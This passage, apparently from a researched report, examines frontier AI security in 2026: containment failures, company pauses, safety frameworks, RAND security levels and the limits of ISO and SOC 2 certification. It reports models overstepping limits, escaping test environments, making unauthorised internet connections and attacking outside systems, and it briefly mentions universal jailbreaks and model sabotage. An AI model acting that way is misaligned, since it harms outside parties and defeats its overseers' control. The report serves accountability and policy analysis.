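| Google | A model got out of its test environment and attacked outside computers | Not given in 杨's summary | None reported in these accounts |

Four companies with different leaders and policies had similar failures within a few months, which weakens the idea that OpenAI's managers were uniquely careless. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to ship, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber testing. Models had evidently become better at finding gaps, and test designers had not kept up.

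But the comparison does not rule out that the industry puts capability first. A developer that hires a contractor to test a dangerous model still has to check that the contractor has cut off internet access, and apparently neither Meta nor Anthropic did so effectively. Because they used the same contractor, one mistake could affect both developers. There is evidence that OpenAI's own people saw the signs and that the tests continued, but there is no comparable public evidence about decisions at the other three. Their managers may have behaved better, or their e-mails may not have been leaked.

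According to 杨, OpenAI had over a dozen of these worrying episodes, more than its competitors. That count does not settle which company is worst, because a company that searches its old logs thoroughly, as OpenAI did after July, will find more incidents, and one that doesn't look will appear safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longstanding critic of its approach to security, told the newspaper that OpenAI had poor controls and sloppy training but that other AI companies were not much better.

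### Figures on staff, spending and time

The most direct test of the claim would compare the money, staff and computing a company devotes to capability with what it devotes to security over the same period. OpenAI has released a few relevant numbers, and reporters have found others, but none provides that comparison.

A single unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That is a large shift if accurate, but it covers only one group of engineers. Comparing security staffing with model development would require knowing how many people already worked on security and how many researchers work on new models. It is also unclear how long the reassignment will last.

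In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitors. This is a substantial amount of computing, which helps to explain why the company had not monitored everything before. The estimate covers only inference (running models rather than training them), and only the part that OpenAI monitors, so it does not mean that 20 percent of OpenAI's computing goes to security. The post does not give a headcount or budget for security.

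Testing time is even harder to compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes a 2024 model whose safety tests reportedly took one week. A week could be far too little for a model with new abilities, even if it is plenty for one much like its predecessor. A useful record would show how much time the testers asked for and how much they got. The 2026 e-mails come closer because they apparently show what staff wanted and what managers told them, but they don't give a number of days.

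Companies probably spend more on capability than on security, but this has not been measured. Even complete accounts would be hard to interpret, because training a frontier model costs so much that security could be a small share of spending at a very well-protected company. Decisions in which capability and security conflicted are better evidence.

### Work that OpenAI slowed or stopped

By that standard, events in the second half of 2026 are real evidence against the claim. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI put its largest planned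 reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

The company gave slightly different explanations for the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a post the same day, it attributed the pause to both the incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had promised to pause at that level. Either way, it paused after the danger had become hard to ignore. Acting on the e-mails in the spring or the alert in June would have shown more about its priorities.

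The changes did not work at once. According to 杨, OpenAI admitted in late September that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from getting onto the internet, and that it had found other unnoticed, unauthorised connections when it searched past activity. It again paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September it said it would hold back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

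That last decision is probably the best sign of a change at OpenAI. Earlier in the year, executives had reportedly pointed to the release date when employees warned about testing. In September, OpenAI moved the release date after researchers warned about a model. But by then state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the company presumably knew that the New York Times story was coming, since it ran the day after the announcement with a comment from OpenAI's spokesman. Managers might listen to their researchers only while the company is under this kind of scrutiny.

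Governments can also influence release dates. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. Release dates are evidently less fixed than the executives implied in their answer to the two employees.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's slowdown is in some ways stronger evidence because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026 he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,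 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Six weeks could use up much of a lead the size Brundage estimated in 2025. In terms of the two-company game, Anthropic risked being the only company to secure its models.

The training delay may slow Anthropic's progress by much less than six weeks, since its smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks of work on access controls could still be very useful, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. But the delay is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic will sacrifice for security if it gives up only a few days of progress rather than six weeks.

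### Changed priorities or one person's decision

Anthropic's recent history makes its delay hard to interpret. The company used to promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic nevertheless delayed a training run three months later.

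Anthropic cut a promise to pause from its policy and then chose to slow down anyway, which no one could have predicted from the policy alone. The more generous interpretation is that its leaders take the risk seriously whatever the policy says. Even so, Amodei, who announced the delay, could presumably shorten it, and the next decision depends on whether the same leaders are still in charge and what they think at the time.

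OpenAI's pause depended less on one person's judgment, because the company had written down in advance what would trigger it. But OpenAI also wrote the trigger and decided whether Astra had reached it. Employees told the New York Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made most daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Reuters reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. This lets him move engineers between product development and security, which one source said he did. It also means that someone responsible for finishing products is judging how long they can be delayed for security work.

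OpenAI's new rule on alerts would be harder for a hurried manager to get around. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test kept running because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, responders would have been expected to pause it unless they could rule out a real problem in time, at least if the monitors had rated the alert severe enough. But the responders still work for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can check how often they pause an activity.

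## What developers' own safety frameworks promise on security

One reason OpenAI gave for pausing training in August 2026 was a rule it had published in its safety framework 16 months earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks. Outsiders can read in these frameworks what each company promised to do about security problems, even though they can't watch its managers weigh such a problem against a release date.

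### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the company must then have in place, and a decision on whether the safeguard is good enough. OpenAI's Astra model went through all four.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

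The testers first gave Astra ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. They were concerned that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical for cyber.

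OpenAI requires a set of security controls for models at the High level. For a Critical model, it had promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after it first said Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

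OpenAI's two-week pause did not cover all work on Astra. Some work resumed as it met stricter isolation rules, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether it had specified a Critical standard by then. Its September post describes the new protections in some detail but doesn't set out a standard to compare them with, and OpenAI had never promised to publish one.

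The decision was also OpenAI's. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough and released the model.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), defines five levels of protection by the strongest attacker each is likely to stop, because readers can't tell from a list of controls which attackers it would stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical safeguards |
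|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong logins, up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once | Weights kept on company servers, managed work computers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Weights encrypted even while in use, very restricted connections to them |
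| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights |

The attacker at SL1 is one person with a few days and up to $1,000, while the attacker at SL5 has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not how well a company contains a model under test, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

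### What the three companies promise

Anthropic's main security standard is ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. OpenAI and Google use other names and different triggers.

| Company | Security it aims at | Capability that triggers it | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 or better | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly review of procedure; review of risk reports in some cases |
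| OpenAI | "High" controls, with a "Critical" standard to follow | High capability in weapons, cyber or AI research | Chief executive or a delegate | Regular security audits |
| Google DeepMind | "Security Level 2+" | Critical capability for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Not specified | Outside experts "as needed" |

Anthropic publishes its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry, and the plans promise much less. It thinks a developer should probably have security at roughly SL4 if its model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, and it recommends the same for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 itself in either case. For the weapons model, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the research model, it promises to fund ambitious security research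 and to log all critical development work.

ASL-3 is still demanding by ordinary commercial standards. The controls Anthropic planned for it in 2024 included fake model weights to bait intruders, a ban on unapproved software, and sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices.

OpenAI's High controls include encryption, separated networks, round-the-clock monitoring and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. Most are good practice at any large technology company. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, so a company could meet most of the list whether its defences could stop a foreign state or only ordinary criminals. For its Astra model, OpenAI added stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

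Google is easier to hold to a specific security level because it uses RAND's scale. Its "2+" standard starts from SL2 and adds background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. In 2025 Google also recommended roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research with little human involvement. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats these levels as recommendations and allows the company to go ahead with a lower one if it judges its security adequate on other grounds.

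At all three companies, the decision-makers work for the developer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

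At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google's framework has a governance section but doesn't name who can block a release. A member of the research organisation GovAI criticised this omission in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review.

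Few outside checks test whether someone could steal the weights. Anthropic must commission an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, though the Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. These are good conditions, but the reviewers assess the report without trying to break into Anthropic's systems. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

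OpenAI promises regular third-party audits of its security controls, which is closer to what is needed. How much the public learns from these audits depends on what the auditors test and how much OpenAI publishes, and the company has promised the public only a summary.

### Insiders and other changes since 2025

Among insiders, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

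Anthropic explained that ASL-3 was meant to prevent large numbers of people from getting a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's refusals on many subjects, than through theft. It also thought so few employees were capable of stealing the weights that they did not affect the risk much. For its threshold on AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

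Anthropic may well have been right that a jailbreak was more likely. But a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not undo that the way it can patch a jailbreak. The exclusion may also have covered many people, since it applied to employees who could request access to systems that process the weights. An outsider who took over one of their accounts might get the same access.

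Google, by contrast, added insider protections in April 2026. Anthropic also gives insiders more attention in its newer plans. It intends to use AI to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by employees and models, and it recommends that developers of the most capable models restrict even their own chief executives.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and withdrew its promise to pause. It now publishes goals it calls ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress on them. It also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it says developers should make a strong argument that the risk is low.

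This is more flexible, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument. In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more to examine.

### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

All three frameworks make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

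Google can accept its security as adequate if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. In its 2025 framework, Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The overview of the 2026 version no longer includes that warning, but the rule about matching others has a similar effect.

In 2025 Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Its current policy instead includes two promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until it has matched them.

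Neither promise would apply in a close race where nobody knows how careful the others are, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its delay in November 2026 suggests it meant this.

The companies have a real reason for these clauses. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Similarly, a spy who can easily copy one company's weights has less need to steal an equally good model from a better-protected rival, so the rival's expensive security does less to protect the public.

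However, two poorly protected companies give thieves more opportunities than one, and their models may be good at different things. The argument also doesn't apply to containment, because a model that escapes its developer's test environment can do just as much damage even if rivals are careless.

The more serious objection is that a promise to be as careful as one's rivals may not require much care from anyone. Suppose two developers have similar models that call for SL4, but both have security at SL2. Under a rule like Google's, each could cite the other's security to justify its own without breaking its framework. OpenAI's condition prevents this, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other.

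Promises that depend on rivals can also encourage security. If Anthropic will match careful competitors, those competitors have less reason to fear that it will exploit their caution. But this works only if companies can see one another's security, which they mostly can't. For the same reason, OpenAI could rarely confirm that a rival's weights were poorly protected. If it follows its own wording, it will almost never use the clause to reduce security, which is probably the right result. Google's clause is harder to defend because Google can apply it without proving that the overall risk stays the same and without telling the public.

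### How twelve frameworks scored

The problems extend beyond these three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers with established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 judgments.

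Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 51 percent.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

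Governance has the largest gap, and companies could close much of it by adopting one another's practices. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. All the companies seem to find risk analysis difficult. They all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had identified yet.

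METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses a simpler count, and its result is more favorable. It lists accountability as present in the policies of all 12 companies it covers. But a policy can have a section on accountability without specifying who may stop a release.

The scores measure what companies write, not what they do, so a company would score well for detailed promises it ignored and badly for a vague framework, even if its security were excellent. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. Since security is only one part of one area, we can infer very little from Anthropic's 34 percent about how hard its weights are to steal.

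Some of the results are also out of date because Anthropic and Google both rewrote parts of their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic's new provisions for external review might raise its governance score, while its move away from specific controls could lower its score for treating risks.

### Whether one company would build SL5 alone

None of the three companies promises SL5, and there is a good argument that none will adopt it alone. SL5 would matter most for a model that greatly accelerates AI research. A developer with such a model might use its lead to work more carefully. But if a foreign state copied the weights within weeks, the developer would be competing with a state that had the same model, and could no longer slow down without falling behind.

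Today's models may not need SL5 protection, but it takes years to build, so a company has to start before knowing exactly when it will need it. If rivals don't accept the same delays, the company may lose the lead it wanted to protect.

A cheaper option would be to prepare for SL5 without working under it yet. The company could begin with the parts that AI is unlikely to speed up much, such as secure buildings, and leave some of the software until better models can help. It could also state publicly what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to such a statement, but they stop at SL4.

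One reply to the argument is that AI will make strong security cheaper. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This could make monitoring and repairing software much less expensive, but it wouldn't remove the delays caused by isolated networks and restricted access.

Companies have also tolerated some disruption. According to OpenAI, its new isolation rules caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research in the summer of 2026, yet it released its most capable model soon afterwards. But it made those changes after a serious incident, and the worst of the disruption lasted weeks. SL5 could slow a company for years, and managers might not see it as worthwhile without such an incident.

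Anthropic's research is a better counterexample. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched "moonshot" security projects to find ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers, so at least one company is paying for some of the groundwork without waiting for its rivals. Government contracts could help pay for the rest if the US government preferred to work with the most secure developer.

Without a credible safety agreement that includes the most capable states, Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 seems too low for its goal of ensuring that even groups backed by top-tier states can't cause catastrophic harm by stealing a model that automates AI research. Such a model would surely be a top-priority target, and on RAND's scale only SL5 is meant to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Anthropic would set the level according to the strongest likely attackers outside the agreement,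 so including those states could reduce the need for SL5, and perhaps SL4 would then be enough.

The argument is therefore persuasive about running a company at SL5, but less so about preparing for it. A developer can afford research and some early construction on its own, but is much less likely to accept years of slower work unless its competitors do the same or someone else pays.

### Whether anyone can enforce the frameworks

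The frameworks are strongest on written requirements, one of the four elements that make security rules work, but even these vary a great deal. Google specifies a security level but allows itself alternatives to it. OpenAI lists controls without specifying what kind of attacker they should stop.

The companies have the expertise and money to apply their frameworks, but no independent body has the authority to make them do so. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, because it can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. The Trust can't order the company to strengthen its security under the policy, although the board needs the Trust's approval when Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals.

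The frameworks are even weaker on verification. OpenAI's audits could test its controls, but the company hires the auditors and summarises their findings. Anthropic's yearly review covers procedures and explicitly excludes whether they produced good results. Google promises to test its own infrastructure but gives outsiders no fixed role.

Developers mostly enforce their own frameworks, and a company that finds it has broken a rule can change the rule. California, however, can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report violations and promise to investigate them. Anthropic also promises to protect those employees from retaliation.

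In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of model testing three days late, after promising to test every three months. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and less useful tests. The case was minor, the reason was sensible, and the delay probably did no harm. But a power company that misses a deadline in the grid standards can't extend the deadline itself.

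## How ISO certification and SOC 2 reports work, and what they show

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but both are also certified against standards they can't change alone. The standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of AI. Both are management-system standards, so neither sets a required level of security.

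ISO/IEC 27001 is an ordinary business credential. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives a worldwide count of 96,709 certificates.

### From scope to certificate

A company first decides what the certificate will cover. This scope can range from one local office to a whole corporation, as Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen explain in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026), a study of Finnish technology firms.

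The company then works out what could go wrong within the scope, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. This assessment is "tailored to the needs of the organization", according to the standard's abstract (IEC, 2022). Every company must meet the general requirements, such as running internal audits and having managers review the results, but it has more freedom over safeguards. An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93, and a company can leave any of them out if it gives a reason. It records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar annex with 38 safeguards.

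An outside auditor then examines the company in two stages. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes them for the AI standard from the point of view of Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic. In stage 1, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2, which usually takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches the processes at work and collects evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The company must deal with any shortcomings before it gets the certificate.

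An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years. In each of the next two years, the auditor returns for a shorter check of only a sample of the controls. To renew, the company needs another full audit. According to Özmen and colleagues, a first certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000, which is a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

The certificate itself is very short. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) for DIN, the German standards institute, describes the scope in one phrase about digital platforms for managing standards. It refers to DIN's Statement of Applicability for the safeguards, so someone who sees only the certificate can't tell which ones DIN left out.

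### Who checks the certifiers

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and the companies they inspect pay them. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Each year, according to Sigman, they watch the certifier carry out an audit and review its methods and the competence of its staff. A certifier without accreditation can still sell certificates. One organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO had published the final standard.

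ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems. General rules for certifiers already existed, but ISO (2025) explains that auditors of AI also need specialised knowledge. The standard's table of contents includes conflicts of interest, competence, the scope of certification, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. It also has a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take, which is useful because certifiers that compete on price might otherwise rush audits. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers must now comply with the standard to offer accredited certification.

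Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Schellman, which issued it, already had accreditation from a US body, so the certificate was valid, but the first audit took place under the general rules for certification bodies. Better auditors will probably find more mistakes, but they still have to judge a company against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't make stricter.

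### SOC 2 reports and the NIST framework

SOC 2 is an American alternative to ISO certification, popular with companies that sell online software. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. The firm gives its opinion and describes what it tested and found.

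A customer can therefore learn much more from a Type 2 report than from a one-page certificate, but the public rarely sees these reports. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers the company's latest report only to users with an account. That report covers the year to 30 June 2026 and four of the five criteria, leaving out processing integrity. Five days after that year ended, OpenAI's staff found the administrator-level break-in that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

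The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has much the same purpose as ISO/IEC 42001. It is voluntary guidance on how to govern AI and identify, measure and manage its risks. But NIST offers no certificate for it, so a company that claims to follow the framework is only making a statement about itself.

### Certificates that frontier developers hold

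| Developer | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and some other business products | Consumer and business products and models | Type 2, for the API and business products |
| Anthropic | Listed for commercial products | Anthropic's AI management system | Types 1 and 2, listed for commercial products |

OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system for "OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". The API is the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) adds products such as Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI updated that page a week after disclosing its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The page lists no training clusters or test environments, but OpenAI wrote it for customers, who mostly want to know about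 the products they buy. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examined the places where OpenAI trains and tests its models, although the audits may well cover some shared systems, such as staff logins.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is broader. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, it covers the company's models as well as its products, and OpenAI's role in producing them, so an auditor should have looked at how OpenAI manages model development. Security is only one of the standard's subjects; others include bias, transparency and human oversight.

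Anthropic lists its certificates on a help page about its commercial products. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) states that SOC 2 auditors have assessed the production environment that hosts Claude for Enterprise. A production environment is where a company runs its service for customers, and Anthropic could train and test its models somewhere else.

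Google's position is similar. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA names Google Cloud, which sells AI services to businesses, among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and notes that large technology companies have obtained them for "parts of their AI operations".

### A certificate that covers only the customer product

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, sells an AI assistant to banks. The banks ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so Larkfield defines the certificate's scope as "operation and support of Larkfield Assistant for business customers". This includes the servers that handle customer requests, the database that holds customer files, and the 60 employees who run them. It excludes the training cluster, where 300 researchers can access the weights of the next model, and the test environment, where Larkfield measures how well its models can hack.

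The auditor spends two weeks on the product. She samples 25 staff accounts and finds that two belong to people who have left the company. Larkfield closes the accounts and changes its procedure for departing employees, which makes the banks' files safer, and it gets its certificate.

A month later, a researcher copies the unreleased weights from the training cluster to a personal drive. That same week, a model under test finds a gap in its isolation and breaks into another company's server. Neither incident involves a system in the certificate's scope, so Larkfield can keep the certificate on its website, and it is still accurate. At the next yearly check, the auditor might ask whether the product has the same weaknesses, but she has no duty to inspect the cluster.

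The certified controls do protect the copy of the released model on the product's servers. But a thief needs only one copy, and if the training cluster also holds that model, the thief can take the weights from there.

Something similar happened to SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator. Its certificate under the national ISMS-P scheme, which is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001, covered only customer services such as its membership programme. When the company violated the data protection law, this narrow certificate did not entitle it to a lower fine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*

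### How much risk a certified company can accept

Including the training cluster in the scope would not guarantee strong security there. Suppose Larkfield includes it and scores each risk by rating likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. It rates theft of the weights by a foreign state 3 for likelihood and 5 for damage, which gives a score of 15. Larkfield's policy is to accept any risk that scores 16 or less, so a manager signs a form accepting this one, and the company adds no safeguards.

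A rival gives the same risk the same score but accepts nothing above 8, so it spends two years isolating its network. Both companies can get the same certificate, even though Larkfield might be at SL2 on RAND's scale and its rival close to SL4. The auditor checks that each company followed its own method consistently and that someone with authority accepted whatever risk remained. She can object to a careless or implausible assessment, but ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't set a limit that would let her reject 16 as too high.

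The standard is this flexible because it has to suit any organisation, from a dental practice to a bank, and no single limit would make sense for all of them. The flexibility works reasonably well when the company bears most of the loss from a bad decision.

An AI developer's decisions also affect outsiders. According to the definition quoted by Özmen and colleagues, the purpose of the standard's management system is to achieve "business objectives". A company could therefore rate damage mainly by its own losses and underinvest in security, as Gordon and Loeb's model predicts. ISO/IEC 42001 is better in this respect because it requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society, but it also lets them decide how much harm is acceptable.

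### What losing a certificate costs

Losing an ISO certificate hurts a company mostly through lost business, and does not in itself lead to a fine. Microsoft, for example, requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to Sigman. A supplier that lost its certificate could lose its contract with Microsoft.

South Korea's experience suggests that certifiers rarely revoke certificates, even after a breach. By December 2025, 27 of the 263 companies with ISMS-P certificates had suffered data breaches, and none had lost its certificate. An official told Asia Business Daily that because the scheme was voluntary, there was no clear next step after a revocation, such as requiring the company to recertify.

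Korean regulators can cut a company's fine after a breach by up to 50 percent for efforts to protect personal data, and holding a certificate can count as such an effort. In the two-company game with a 30 percent chance of detection, halving the fine of 5 would cut the expected penalty from 1.5 to 0.75, and both companies would skip security again. Such a discount therefore makes sense only if companies need good security to get the certificate.

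The Korean government has tried to fix this. In December 2025 it immediately put into effect stricter rules for cancelling certificates, according to MLex's *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications* (2025). Companies can now lose their certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people. In April 2026 the government announced a larger reform, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as a response to the gap between paper compliance and actual security. Auditors will review companies' documents and also try to break into their systems, and certification will become compulsory for the companies that hold the most personal data. The government aims to complete the reform in 2027.

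Certificates may still reduce fines. *'ISMS-P 유지' KT···개보위 과징금 감경 요소 되나* (김, 2026) reported in July that the telecoms company KT had kept its ISMS-P certificate while waiting to learn its fine for a data breach. Regulators had already counted certificates in favour of Woori Card and Coupang, an online retailer whose breach affected 33.7 million customers. 김 expected any reduction for KT to be limited, partly because the government had become less forgiving.

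### Security gaps in three AI governance documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines whether companies can rely on AI governance documents for security. It covers the NIST framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line for recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. They rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, and the researchers dropped those the experts rejected.

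The researchers identified 136 concerns, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The best-known result is a "compliance-security gap" of 69 percent for NIST, 75 percent for ALTAI and 80 percent for the UK toolkit. According to the paper's formula, these figures are the share of concerns that the researchers rated as serious (high or extremely high), although the paper presents them as the share of risks that each document leaves unaddressed. The UK toolkit's score therefore doesn't mean that a company using it would still face 80 percent of its risks.

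The figures are also inconsistent. If we recalculate the gap from the paper's counts of high and extremely high concerns, NIST and the UK toolkit both get 63 percent and ALTAI gets 61 percent, so the differences between the documents almost disappear. Elsewhere the paper gives NIST's gap as 56 percent, and one table has the totals for NIST and ALTAI swapped.

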